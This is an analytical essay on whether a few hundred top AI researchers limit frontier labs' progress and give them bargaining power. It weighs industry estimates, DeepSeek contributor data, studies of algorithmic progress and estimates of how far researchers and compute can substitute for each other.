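# Top AI Researchers as a Constraint on Frontier Labs and a Source of Bargaining Power

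## The claim and what would make it true

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies or divisions of companies that train AI models that are among the best in the world. These labs employ thousands of people, but many in the industry believe that at most a few hundred researchers produce the large gains in what the models can do. On this view, these "top researchers" are harder to get than money or chips, and a lab that attracts them has something that investors and governments want and cannot easily find elsewhere.

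The claim comes in stronger and weaker versions. In early 2025, a venture capitalist repeated in Brookings' *Researchers United?* an AI technologist's remark that "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The essay acknowledged that the number had since grown, but still called the loss of staff "potentially fatal" for a lab. A few months later, the main argument of Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* was that computing power had become more abundant and talent was now the bottleneck. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further in June 2026. He said on a podcast that a dozen or a couple of dozen elite researchers are enough for a meaningful advance, as Çıtak (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs*. In October 2026, Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots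 rebellion* that the bidding for such people had given them "enormous leverage over their employers".

Several of these speakers have a financial interest in whether the claim is true. Venture investors back small teams of star researchers, and Zuckerberg had spent the previous year hiring such researchers at very high pay. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to examine each part of the claim before believing it.

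The claim has three parts: few people can do the work (scarcity), progress would be noticeably slower without them (dependence), and somebody can therefore obtain or refuse something (power). Each can be true while the next is false. If only 200 people alive could lead a very large training run, but the world's labs needed only 20 of them at a time, the skill would be rare but no lab would be short of it. If a lab would collapse without its best people, but they had nowhere else to go, they would still have little to bargain with. The claim is also vague about who the "somebody" is, which causes a good deal of confusion.

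### What a lab does with its researchers

A frontier lab resembles a steel mill in outline, but unlike a mill it is still trying to find its recipe, and the target moves as its rivals improve. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of such a lab, makes the comparison. In its description, large quantities of data go in, an energy-hungry process transforms them, and a model comes out that other businesses build on.

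Most of the daily work is therefore running experiments. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, described it in a podcast interview that a reader quotes in the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*. Researchers have long lists of ideas. They try an idea on a small model, then on larger ones, and plot the results to see whether the gain survives. Often it doesn't, and some changes that help a small model hurt a big one. Nobody can test everything at full size, so researchers have to decide from thin evidence which ideas to try at the next scale. Douglas says the hard part of the job is making that decision and working out why failed ideas failed. Coming up with ideas is easy by comparison. People in the field call skill at the hard part "research taste".

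The work needs four inputs: researchers, computing power, data and money. Money matters mostly because it buys the rest. Even within research, every lab must divide its computing power between experiments ("research compute") and a big training run of the best recipe so far. Researchers affect how much the lab gets out of the other inputs. In 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a September 2026 article on the hiring war in China, a Chinese headhunter says that with the right people, the computing power and data don't go to waste. One complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, the article reports, so pursuing the wrong idea can cost a lab more than several researchers' annual pay.

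This is a good argument for caring who the researchers are, but a weaker one for wanting more of them.

### Two tests of dependence

An input is a binding constraint if a little more of it would noticeably speed up progress, given the other inputs available. There are two natural ways to check this for researchers. The hiring test measures how much faster progress would go if a lab gained one more top researcher. The walkout test measures how many would have to leave before progress fell by half. People tend to treat these as the same question and use a confident answer to either as an answer to both.

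Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a lab that can run only ten large experiments at once. A "merely very good" researcher draws insights from two of the ten, and a superstar from three. If the lab already has one very good researcher, a second contributes little, because both end up with the same two insights. Hiring a superstar instead raises the number of insights from two to three. But the superstar's value also depends on who is already at the lab, since a second superstar who spots the same three insights adds nothing.

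Epoch AI also cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that treats research as apple-picking. Researchers search independently, and each extra unit of effort finds new ideas in proportion to the number still undiscovered. If there are N ideas to find and L units of effort, the lab finds N × (1 − e^(−aL)) of them, where a measures the researchers' skill. The value of adding another researcher shrinks exponentially as L grows. Epoch AI points out that it would shrink less if researchers coordinated or thought differently from one another.

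Interviews with working AI researchers support the same conclusion. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked them to imagine a large increase in research labour, supplied by AI. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main limit on any speed-up, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. This is evidence that more labour would not help much. It is weaker evidence about the effect of better labour, and very weak evidence about what would happen if the current researchers left.

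The best available numbers for the walkout test are guesses on a web forum. In *notfnofn's Shortform*, Terence Coelho, posting as notfnofn, asked roughly how many technical researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier progress over the next year. One commenter replied with a small model, which assumed that computing power would keep growing despite the departures, that those who quit were a random selection, and that nobody replaced them. Its median estimate was that 94% would have to quit, with a middle range of 85% to 99%. In some runs no walkout was large enough, because computing power alone supplied more than half of the progress. The commenter conceded that this can't be right for a lab with hardly anyone left to run the machines.

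Coelho had instead wanted to know how many people it would take if you could pick the most important ones and the labs could hire replacements. Another commenter guessed that each lab has about 100 people who are very hard to replace, and credited most of a lab's success to a few dozen people. A third estimated that the top researchers were 10 to 50 times as valuable as the weakest colleague in good standing, but doubted that the amount of labour at the labs was a serious bottleneck.

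These answers look contradictory and needn't be. Imagine a lab of 1,000 researchers in which 50 stars each contribute 30 units of progress a year and the other 950 contribute one unit each. The total is 2,450. If contributions simply add up:

| Change | Effect on progress |
|---|---|
| One more star joins | up 1.2% |
| 41 stars leave | down by half |
| 43 stars leave and ordinary hires fill their seats | down by half |
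| 500 people leave at random | down by about half |

So one more star would add little to this lab's progress, but losing the right 4% or so of its staff would cut that progress in half. Epoch AI's ten-experiment lab shows the reverse pattern. Its first superstar raises output by 50%, but if that person leaves, output falls only from three insights to two, and the lab would also have to lose every very good researcher before output fell by half. Neither example describes a real lab, but they show that the hiring test measures the slope of a curve at the lab's current position, while the walkout test depends on the whole stretch of curve below that point and on how unequal the researchers are.

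In their "slow corporations" essay, Ryan Greenblatt and Lifland question whether the curve can be flat above today's staffing and steep below it. They compare a normal lab, which has 4,000 researchers and a year to work, with a company that has the same total computing power but only 800 middling researchers and one week to use it. If that company would achieve far less, they argue, then a lab with far more and faster researchers than today's should achieve far more. One commenter objected that labs have fitted their methods to the present ratio of people to chips, so any sudden change in the ratio would hurt at first. The forum arithmetic doesn't settle how well researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, which is an empirical question.

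Slowing one lab also doesn't necessarily slow the whole field. A star who moves to another lab may slow the first and speed up the second, leaving overall progress about the same. For this reason, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, asks researchers to pledge to step away from capability work for some months, but only if a set number of colleagues at every frontier lab sign too. It starts from the hunch that many researchers feel powerless alone but could change the trajectory together. In this report's terms, each researcher would matter little by the hiring test, but the group would matter a lot by the walkout test.

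### From dependence to leverage

Leverage is the ability to obtain or refuse something because the other side would lose more from a breakdown. What each side would lose depends on its outside option, meaning what it gets if it walks away. The standard bargaining formula in economics is short:

*A party's payoff = its outside option + its share × (value of the deal − both outside options)*

The part in brackets is the surplus, the extra value that exists only if the two sides agree. The shares add up to one, and in the simplest case each side gets half.

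Suppose a researcher's work is worth $50 million a year to a lab. A rival has offered the researcher $20 million, and the lab could get $10 million of value from the next-best candidate. The surplus from the researcher staying is 50 − 20 − 10 = $20 million. An even split gives each side $10 million on top of its alternative, so the researcher gets $30 million and the lab gets $20 million. Without the rival's offer, the researcher is just as productive, but the surplus rises to $40 million and the researcher's payoff drops to $20 million. Productivity determines the total value to be divided, but a good part of the researcher's bargaining power comes from the rival's offer.

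Researchers who act together can instead lower the lab's outside option. Suppose ten such researchers, each with the $20 million offer, bargain as a group, and the lab could replace any one of them but would be left with nothing if all ten went. The deal is worth $500 million, the group's outside option is $200 million, and the lab's is zero. The group gets its $200 million plus half of the remaining $300 million, for a total of $350 million, or $35 million each instead of $30 million. The threat to leave together raises their pay because the walkout test and the hiring test give different results.

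The same reasoning applies when a lab bargains with a government, and it can work against the lab. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from defence systems and contracts. Soon afterwards OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* recounts. The Pentagon's outside option was another frontier lab. If one lab's model is worth 100 to a government and a rival's is worth 90, the first lab is bargaining over at most 10, however brilliant its staff.

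Unlike ordinary customers, governments can also make the other side's outside option worse. The supply chain designation did that, as did the Pentagon's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct some private production.

### Whose power

Researchers' power over their lab is different from the lab's power over outsiders, but people often cite evidence for one as evidence for the other. Curi's October 2026 report is mostly about researchers' power over their lab. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff said they had helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards backing bills in Illinois and California. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed its policy positions to what the company was seeing in its own technology, and Curi's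 sources said executives were also adapting to a political backlash. These other reasons could also explain the decisions, so the decisions are weak evidence of how much the researchers achieved. Researchers' power also has limits. OpenAI fired three employees that week, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information, and Brookings notes that executives control the budgets and that other people replace those who resign.

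jhallard thinks this internal power can help a lab in its dealings with a government. The essay traces an invented case in which officials force a lab to retrain a model. Researchers work fewer late nights, then three or four key people leave within a month, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. Officials who foresee this have a reason not to push. Executives can also justify refusing by saying truthfully that they could not guarantee the staff's cooperation even if they signed. But this protects the lab only if officials care about having the very best model and believe the researchers would leave.

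This constraint can also work against the lab. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and that policymakers were frustrated with companies that opposed a proposal at some times and supported it at others. A source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. A lab has less to offer in a negotiation if it can't commit its own staff, which makes rivals that can commit theirs more attractive.

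Investors face a similar trade-off. A famous team helps a lab raise money, but whatever the team wins for itself leaves less for shareholders. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people. Here the investor is accepting terms set by the staff rather than terms dictated by the lab.

jhallard's closing contrast shows how tightly the two kinds of power can be linked. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard for its own executives to command and hard for a government to coerce. If automation reduced it to 15 executives overseeing machines, those executives would have far less trouble with their staff, and the government would have far less trouble with them.

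## How many top researchers there are and where they work

jhallard made up the figure of 200 irreplaceable researchers at one lab, but people in the industry quote numbers of about that size for the whole world. The author of the Brookings essay, which passed on the "maybe 100 people" remark, thought the shortage that remained was of people who could extend what the best models can do. Naveen Rao, who founded the model-training company MosaicML, spoke of "only a couple hundred people in the world" with the expertise to train cutting-edge models, according to The Blaze. In July, Fortune (2025) put the number who could push the boundaries of language models and advanced AI research at about 2,000, and credited this only to "estimates".

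A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a far larger number, reported in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025). He thought OpenAI could probably find "many thousands" of suitable people, and that tens or even hundreds of thousands in the world might be capable of the work. He described the enormous pay offers as a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" will work out the few algorithmic ideas still missing, but he thought the real pool was much bigger.

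The estimates run from 100 to more than 100,000, and these accounts include no method for any of them. The estimates do fit the speakers' interests. MosaicML helped other companies train models, a service that is worth more if few people know how to do it. Altman was losing staff to Meta, and a chief executive in that position would like investors to think that replacements are plentiful. The month before, Altman had told employees that Meta had missed OpenAI's "top people" and "had to go quite far down their list", Fortune reported in July 2025. Either Altman was right, and even a company with billions to spend couldn't hire the people it most wanted, or the two companies disagreed about who the top people were.

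Mark Zuckerberg's numbers describe how many people a good team needs, not how many top researchers there are. In September 2025 he said that a lab needs "50 to 100 people" and called the work "a group science project", according to *Mark Zuckerberg said there are very few 'seats on the boat'*. By June 2026 his figure was down to the dozen or couple of dozen mentioned earlier. *Zuckerberg: a Dozen AI Researchers Can Drive Breakthroughs* (2026) notes that this later remark came in a conversation about Biohub, the science organisation he runs with Priscilla Chan. It may therefore not describe what Meta itself needs.

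Meta's elite group, TBD Lab, had about 50 members in September 2025, according to Fortune. A month earlier, Fortune had described Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as overseeing thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers, so counting only TBD Lab's members leaves out most of the people whose work they depend on.

### Counting names

Total headcounts are the easiest figures to find and the least useful, because they include employees who don't work on models. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 later that year, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Anthropic then grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its headcount had increased sixty-fold since the start of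 2023, but these totals give only an upper limit on the number of researchers and little indication of the actual number.

The contributor lists in technical papers come closer. The most thorough study of such lists is about DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose reasoning model R1 startled American investors in January 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the 223 people credited on the lab's first five papers, published between January 2024 and February 2025. The paper on V3, the general-purpose model on which R1 was built, had 197 authors. It listed 148 of them under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance.

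Two of the five papers also singled out "core contributors". One named 4 of 39 people, and the later R1 paper named 18 of 194. The four from the earlier list were all among the 18 and had worked on all five papers. DeepSeek clearly had a stable central group, since 31 people worked on all five papers, nearly all of them in research and engineering, and another 50 worked on four. It also promoted people quickly, as 14 of R1's 18 core contributors had not carried that label before.

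These lists make it possible to see where "a few hundred" might come from. Suppose the world has eight frontier labs, and each has a core of the same size:

| What counts as the core | People per lab | Across eight labs |
|---|---|---|
| Core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 | 18 | 144 |
| DeepSeek staff on all five papers | 31 | 248 |
| Meta's TBD Lab | about 50 | about 400 |
| Top of Zuckerberg's 2025 range | 100 | 800 |

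Almost any sensible definition of a top researcher gives a count of a few hundred. But this counts jobs, and it would be the same whether 500 or 50,000 people in the world could do them.

Contributor lists have other weaknesses. The rules for giving credit change over time. DeepSeek's first paper named 53 people in business, compliance, annotation and design without making them authors, and 40 of them became authors on later papers, so some of the growth in its author lists comes from broader rules for authorship. The label "research and engineering" also groups people who invent training methods with people who keep thousands of chips running, and a lab might find either harder to replace. Contributor lists can also miss people whose work a lab keeps secret.

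Citations give a rough idea of how unevenly published output is spread. Zegart and Johnston compared DeepSeek's staff with the 265 authors listed on the system card for OpenAI's o1, a document describing the model and its safety testing. Citations were unevenly spread in both groups, but much more so in OpenAI's. OpenAI's authors averaged 4,403 citations with a median of 338, so the less-cited half can account for at most about 4% of the group's total. DeepSeek's staff averaged just over 1,000 with a median of 249, so their less-cited half can account for up to about 12%.

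These citation counts don't measure how much someone contributed to a model. An excellent infrastructure engineer may have no citations. Citations also result from success as well as predicting it. In a June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution, the same two researchers found that the median for DeepSeek's authors had risen from 249 to 681, partly because other scientists had been citing the lab's 2025 work.

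### Who made the big discoveries

Another way to test the claim is to trace the gains back to the people behind them. Algorithmic progress here means reaching the same performance with less computation. An earlier estimate put the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced it.

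Researchers began with small models, changing one ingredient at a time, such as the optimiser or the method for tracking word order, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most changes cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older kind of network, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

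That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage that grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 implies a 352-fold gain from switching to the Transformer.

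The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a bigger model rather than more data. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper found that the two should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets.

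Because such gains multiply, the paper measures each innovation's share on a logarithmic scale, where two tenfold improvements each count as half of a hundredfold one. By this measure, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct, and the two innovations together account for 88%. If the full 22,000-fold estimate is right, the two innovations would still account for a little over 70%.

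Eight people wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, and 22 wrote the Chinchilla paper. If authorship is a fair guide, about thirty people made the discoveries behind most of eleven years of measured progress. This is the best evidence that a small number of people produce large gains.

The Transformer and Chinchilla papers are weak evidence for a lasting elite, because no name appears on both. A company that had hired all eight inventors of the Transformer would still have lacked the people who found the next big improvement. Reputation was also a poor guide. The scaling rule that Chinchilla corrected came from ten people, including several future founders of Anthropic. Later work traced their error partly to drawing conclusions from models that were too small.

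These numbers are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and all the results for 2023 are extrapolated from there. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune Transformers and much less time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

The study's omissions matter more for counting people. It stops at 2023, so it misses most of the work on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before answering. It includes no experiments on training data, although it cites a September 2026 argument by Patel and Han that data now supplies most of the progress in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It also doesn't count engineering that makes a large training run faster or more reliable without reducing the number of calculations. Progress of these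 kinds might come from a few brilliant people or equally from hundreds of competent ones making small improvements, and a study of this design can't show which.

### Finding, definition or guess

"A few hundred" is probably too low as an estimate of how many people can build a model close to the best, because others tend to catch up soon after a lab shows that something is possible. Epoch AI gives two examples in an essay on how innovations spread. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several labs also produced reasoning models after OpenAI released o1. A lab that only wants to stay near the frontier can hire from the larger group of people who can copy an advance, which is easier than inventing one.

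If the phrase means the people at the centre of today's frontier labs, it is about right, though mostly as a matter of definition. The count depends on who is included in the core, and Zuckerberg's 100 is more than five times the number of R1's core contributors.

For bargaining, the relevant count is the number of researchers labs could not replace. Both that number and Altman's much larger one are guesses. Researchers can show that they choose the right experiments on a frontier model only if they work at a lab that has one. There is no record of the people who would have been good at this but never got the chance. The number of proven researchers will therefore track the number of these jobs, however many other people have the talent.

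The number of people with this experience is almost certainly growing, because the labs are growing. In its update, the Hoover Institution counted 356 DeepSeek authors on seven papers, 60% more than the 223 in its original count, despite using a stricter rule for inclusion.

The update also reports that the team appearing on every paper held steady at 31. This group can shrink but can't grow, because anyone who joined after the first paper is excluded, so the steady count isn't evidence that the elite stays the same size while the workforce grows. Taken at face value, it means that DeepSeek kept all 31 people. But the two lists of 31 may not contain the same people, since the update gives the team's earlier median as roughly 700 citations, while the original study gave 501.

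If a top researcher is someone clearly better than the rest of the field, the pool also can't grow much, because training more people raises the standard. A lab competing for first place may care about that ranking, but a government that wants a capable model probably has less reason to.

### Where they come from and where they work

The two largest gains in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting came from Google, which produced the Transformer, and its subsidiary DeepMind, which produced Chinchilla. Both discoveries were published and rivals built on them, so employing the discoverers gave Google a head start at most.

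There is little evidence about where top researchers work today. OpenAI's British arm had an average of only 110 employees in 2025, counting all staff, according to Ingham (2026) in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. *AI Talent Concentration* reports that 38% of top-tier AI researchers in the United States were born in China, 37% in the United States and 25% elsewhere. It also reports that the share of top-tier researchers working abroad fell from 55% in 2019 to 42% in 2022. These figures are several years old and describe AI research in general, not the staff of frontier labs. They suggest that American labs draw heavily on researchers from China, their main competitor, and that fewer top researchers were moving abroad.

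DeepSeek built its models with a team trained mostly in China. Zegart and Johnston found career records for 201 of its authors. Of these, 197 had studied or worked at a Chinese institution, and 111 (55%) had never had an affiliation anywhere else. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent just a year in the United States. In the 2026 update, the share who had spent their whole recorded careers in China was nearly the same, at 145 of 271 authors (53.5%).

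The study's records come from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers, and some of the matches between researchers and records look doubtful. The study lists current affiliations with Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. Confusing two researchers with the same name would usually add foreign jobs and extra citations to a person's record. If that happened often, even more of DeepSeek's staff were trained in China than the study reports, and their work is cited less.

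DeepSeek's core team looks more international than the rest of its researchers. Only 10 of the 31 people on every paper, about a third, had exclusively Chinese careers, compared with more than half of all authors with known affiliations. The 80 authors with American experience were also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. China can clearly supply most of a frontier lab's staff by itself, but it is less clear whether it could have supplied DeepSeek's core without foreign universities and employers.

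Zegart and Johnston also argue that the United States is failing to retain talent, because most of the authors who trained there have since gone back to China. In the update, 70.3% of internationally mobile authors ended up in China. But the sample includes only people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so it excludes anyone who trained in the United States and stayed to work for OpenAI or Google. Measuring retention would require starting with everyone who came to the United States to train and tracking where they went.

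## Researchers and computing power as inputs to AI research

A lab that is short of top researchers might make up for it with more computing power, or it might find that extra chips are little use without people who know what to run on them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case plenty of one is little help when the other is short. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, gave the first estimate of this elasticity for frontier labs. They studied whether AI systems that do research would run short of computing power, but the elasticity is also relevant to how much a lab depends on its human staff.

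### A formula for research

Whitfill and Wu start with an equation for how fast a lab's algorithms get better:

*Rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, H)^λ*

Here A is the current quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and H is the number of human researchers. F combines K and H into a single measure of research effort, and θ only sets the scale. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. If it is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last, because the lab has already found the easier ideas. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for teams duplicating each other's work. If λ were 0.7, doubling research effort would speed up improvement by only 62%.

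Substitution between people and chips happens inside F:

*F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is very large, a lab can swap researchers for compute almost freely. If σ is close to zero, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and whichever is scarcer limits research effort. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × H^(1 − γ), the usual textbook case between these extremes. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort for any value of σ.

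### Estimating substitution from prices

No lab has halved its research staff to see what happens, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what labs buy. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. A lab that can easily replace people with chips will move heavily towards chips, while a lab that needs fixed proportions will hardly change. If labs choose the cheapest mix for the research they want to do, the formula implies a straight line:

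*ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant*

The wage is w, the price of compute is r, and the slope of the line is σ. Doubling the wage relative to the price of compute would lead a lab to use six times as much compute per employee if the slope is 2.58, but only 7% more if it is 0.1.

The data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and run to 2024 for all four. Each observation is one lab in one year. The paper reports 27 observations, although the years it lists add up to 25. The regression gives each lab its own baseline, so the estimate comes from changes within labs over time.

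The result was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu also had a reason to doubt that raw compute was the right input. As frontier models grow, an experiment may have to grow too if it is to be informative about them. Their alternative replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

*E = x × K/T*

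A lab can run about xK/T useful experiments, where K is the compute it has for experiments, T is the compute that goes into training its models, and x is how many times smaller than full size a model can be and still support reliable conclusions. If K is a third of T and researchers can draw reliable conclusions from models a thousandth of the full size, then x is 1,000 and the lab can run about 333 useful experiments. Doubling both K and T doesn't change that number.

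This change adds T to the regression, and the estimate drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of fixed proportions. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in their data, the standard error rose to 0.42, so much milder values, up to about 0.7, would also fit.

### Why the estimates diverge

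Both estimates reflect a fall in wages as a share of labs' research spending. The price of a calculation was falling steeply relative to wages, and labs bought so many more calculations that their spending on compute outgrew their spending on staff, as one would expect if compute can replace people. But frontier models were growing faster than calculations were getting cheaper, so the price of one near-frontier experiment was rising relative to wages. If labs spend a growing share of their budget on something that is getting more expensive, they presumably can't do without it. The estimates differ in whether they assume researchers need calculations or tests of ideas at close to full size.

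Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding T shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it changed the estimate greatly. This favours the version with near-frontier experiments, though not decisively, because if both versions are wrong, adding T could just as well have moved the estimate further from the truth.

The larger problem is that nobody outside the labs knows K. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. If the true ratio never changed, any error in it would be absorbed into the constant, but if it did change, both estimates could be wrong.

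The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the version that counts experiments. If K is always a third of T, every lab runs the same number of near-frontier experiments every year by assumption. Training compute then appears on both sides of the regression and cancels out. The regression tests only whether a lab's headcount moved with relative wages, for a given amount of training compute, and it hardly did. This may be because researchers and experiments are complements, or because labs were hiring as fast as they could raise money and find people, whatever the price. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

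The one-third ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the training runs behind OpenAI's released models took only 9.6% of its R&D compute spending that year. On that estimate, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on experiments and other research for every dollar on final runs, compared with the 33 cents implied by the regression's ratio. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, since training a model that is never released could count as either training or research.

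The other data are rough too. Headcounts include operations and product staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way, the raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute mild complements rather than strong substitutes. They still describe the results of their checks as "qualitatively similar". Using only the years from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with either substitutes or complements. The estimate based on experiments stayed close to zero or below it in all the checks, but this is less reassuring if the fixed ratio is producing the result.

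Later work hasn't produced a better estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings "inconclusive", and both are among the nine economists who wrote it. It proposes that labs randomly assign teams different amounts of staff and compute, then compare their results. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

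*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. This value comes from an existing model of AI and economic growth, so it adds no new evidence about labs. It describes how easily one research task can replace another when AI systems do some of the tasks, and the model leaves out compute for experiments.

### Doubling and halving the staff

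A small example shows how much is at stake in the choice of elasticity. Take a lab in which researchers and compute have equal weight, and set both at 1, so that research effort is also 1. Then double the researchers and leave compute alone. With an elasticity of 2.58, ρ is 0.612 and research effort becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 2^0.612)^(1/0.612), or 1.47. With an elasticity of 0.1, ρ is −9 and research effort becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 2^−9)^(−1/9), or 1.08. The same formula gives the other figures in this table:

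| Elasticity | Researchers double | Researchers halve | Unlimited researchers | Share who must leave to halve research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | +47% | −27% | no ceiling | 85% |
| 1 | +41% | −29% | no ceiling | 75% |
| 0.61 | +36% | −32% | +196% | 69% |
| 0.1 | +8% | −46% | +8% | 54% |

In the bottom row, doubling a lab's staff achieves almost all the gain possible from adding researchers, because the lab runs out of experiments for them to work on. If half of the original staff leave instead, people become the scarce input, some compute goes unused, and research effort falls by nearly half. The hiring test and the walkout test can therefore give opposite results even when all researchers are equally good.

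The 46% loss depends on the lab starting with people and experiments in balance. If it had hired twice as many researchers as that balance requires, losing half of them would restore the balance and cut research effort by only 7%. A lab with a long queue for computing power may be in this position, and the first departures would then reduce its research effort very little.

With an elasticity of 2.58, the formula gives a lab with no researchers 32% of its original research effort, which is absurd. The forum model of a walkout had the same flaw. Even if 2.58 is right for the range of staffing in the data, it can't be right for a lab that has lost nearly everyone.

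In every row of the table, 1% more researchers would add about 0.5% to research effort, because researchers have half the weight. The elasticity hardly matters for changes this small, but it determines how quickly that return shrinks as the lab hires and how quickly it grows as people leave.

### What labs spend on people and compute

Budgets give a rough idea of the real weights of researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimizes its costs, an input's share of research spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. If another dollar of pay produced more than another dollar of compute, the lab would move money from compute to pay until the two returns were equal. Labs may misjudge these returns, but their budgets would still reflect what they believe.

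The clearest accounts come from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Staff accounted for 25% of the two items combined at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. The researchers' share must be lower, since the staff figures include people who do other work.

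Suppose researchers have a weight of a quarter instead of a half. With an elasticity of 2.58, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 22% and halving it reduces output by 14%. With an elasticity of 0.1, doubling the number raises output by just 3%, but halving it still reduces output by 42%. A small share of the budget is therefore weak evidence that a lab could manage without its staff.

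Anthropic is a much larger lab, but its accounts are harder to interpret because much of its compute serves customers. Compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, or 58%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first half of 2026 the share was about 53%, calculated from the revenue, operating loss and compute bill in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that half-year's $8.95 billion compute bill went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

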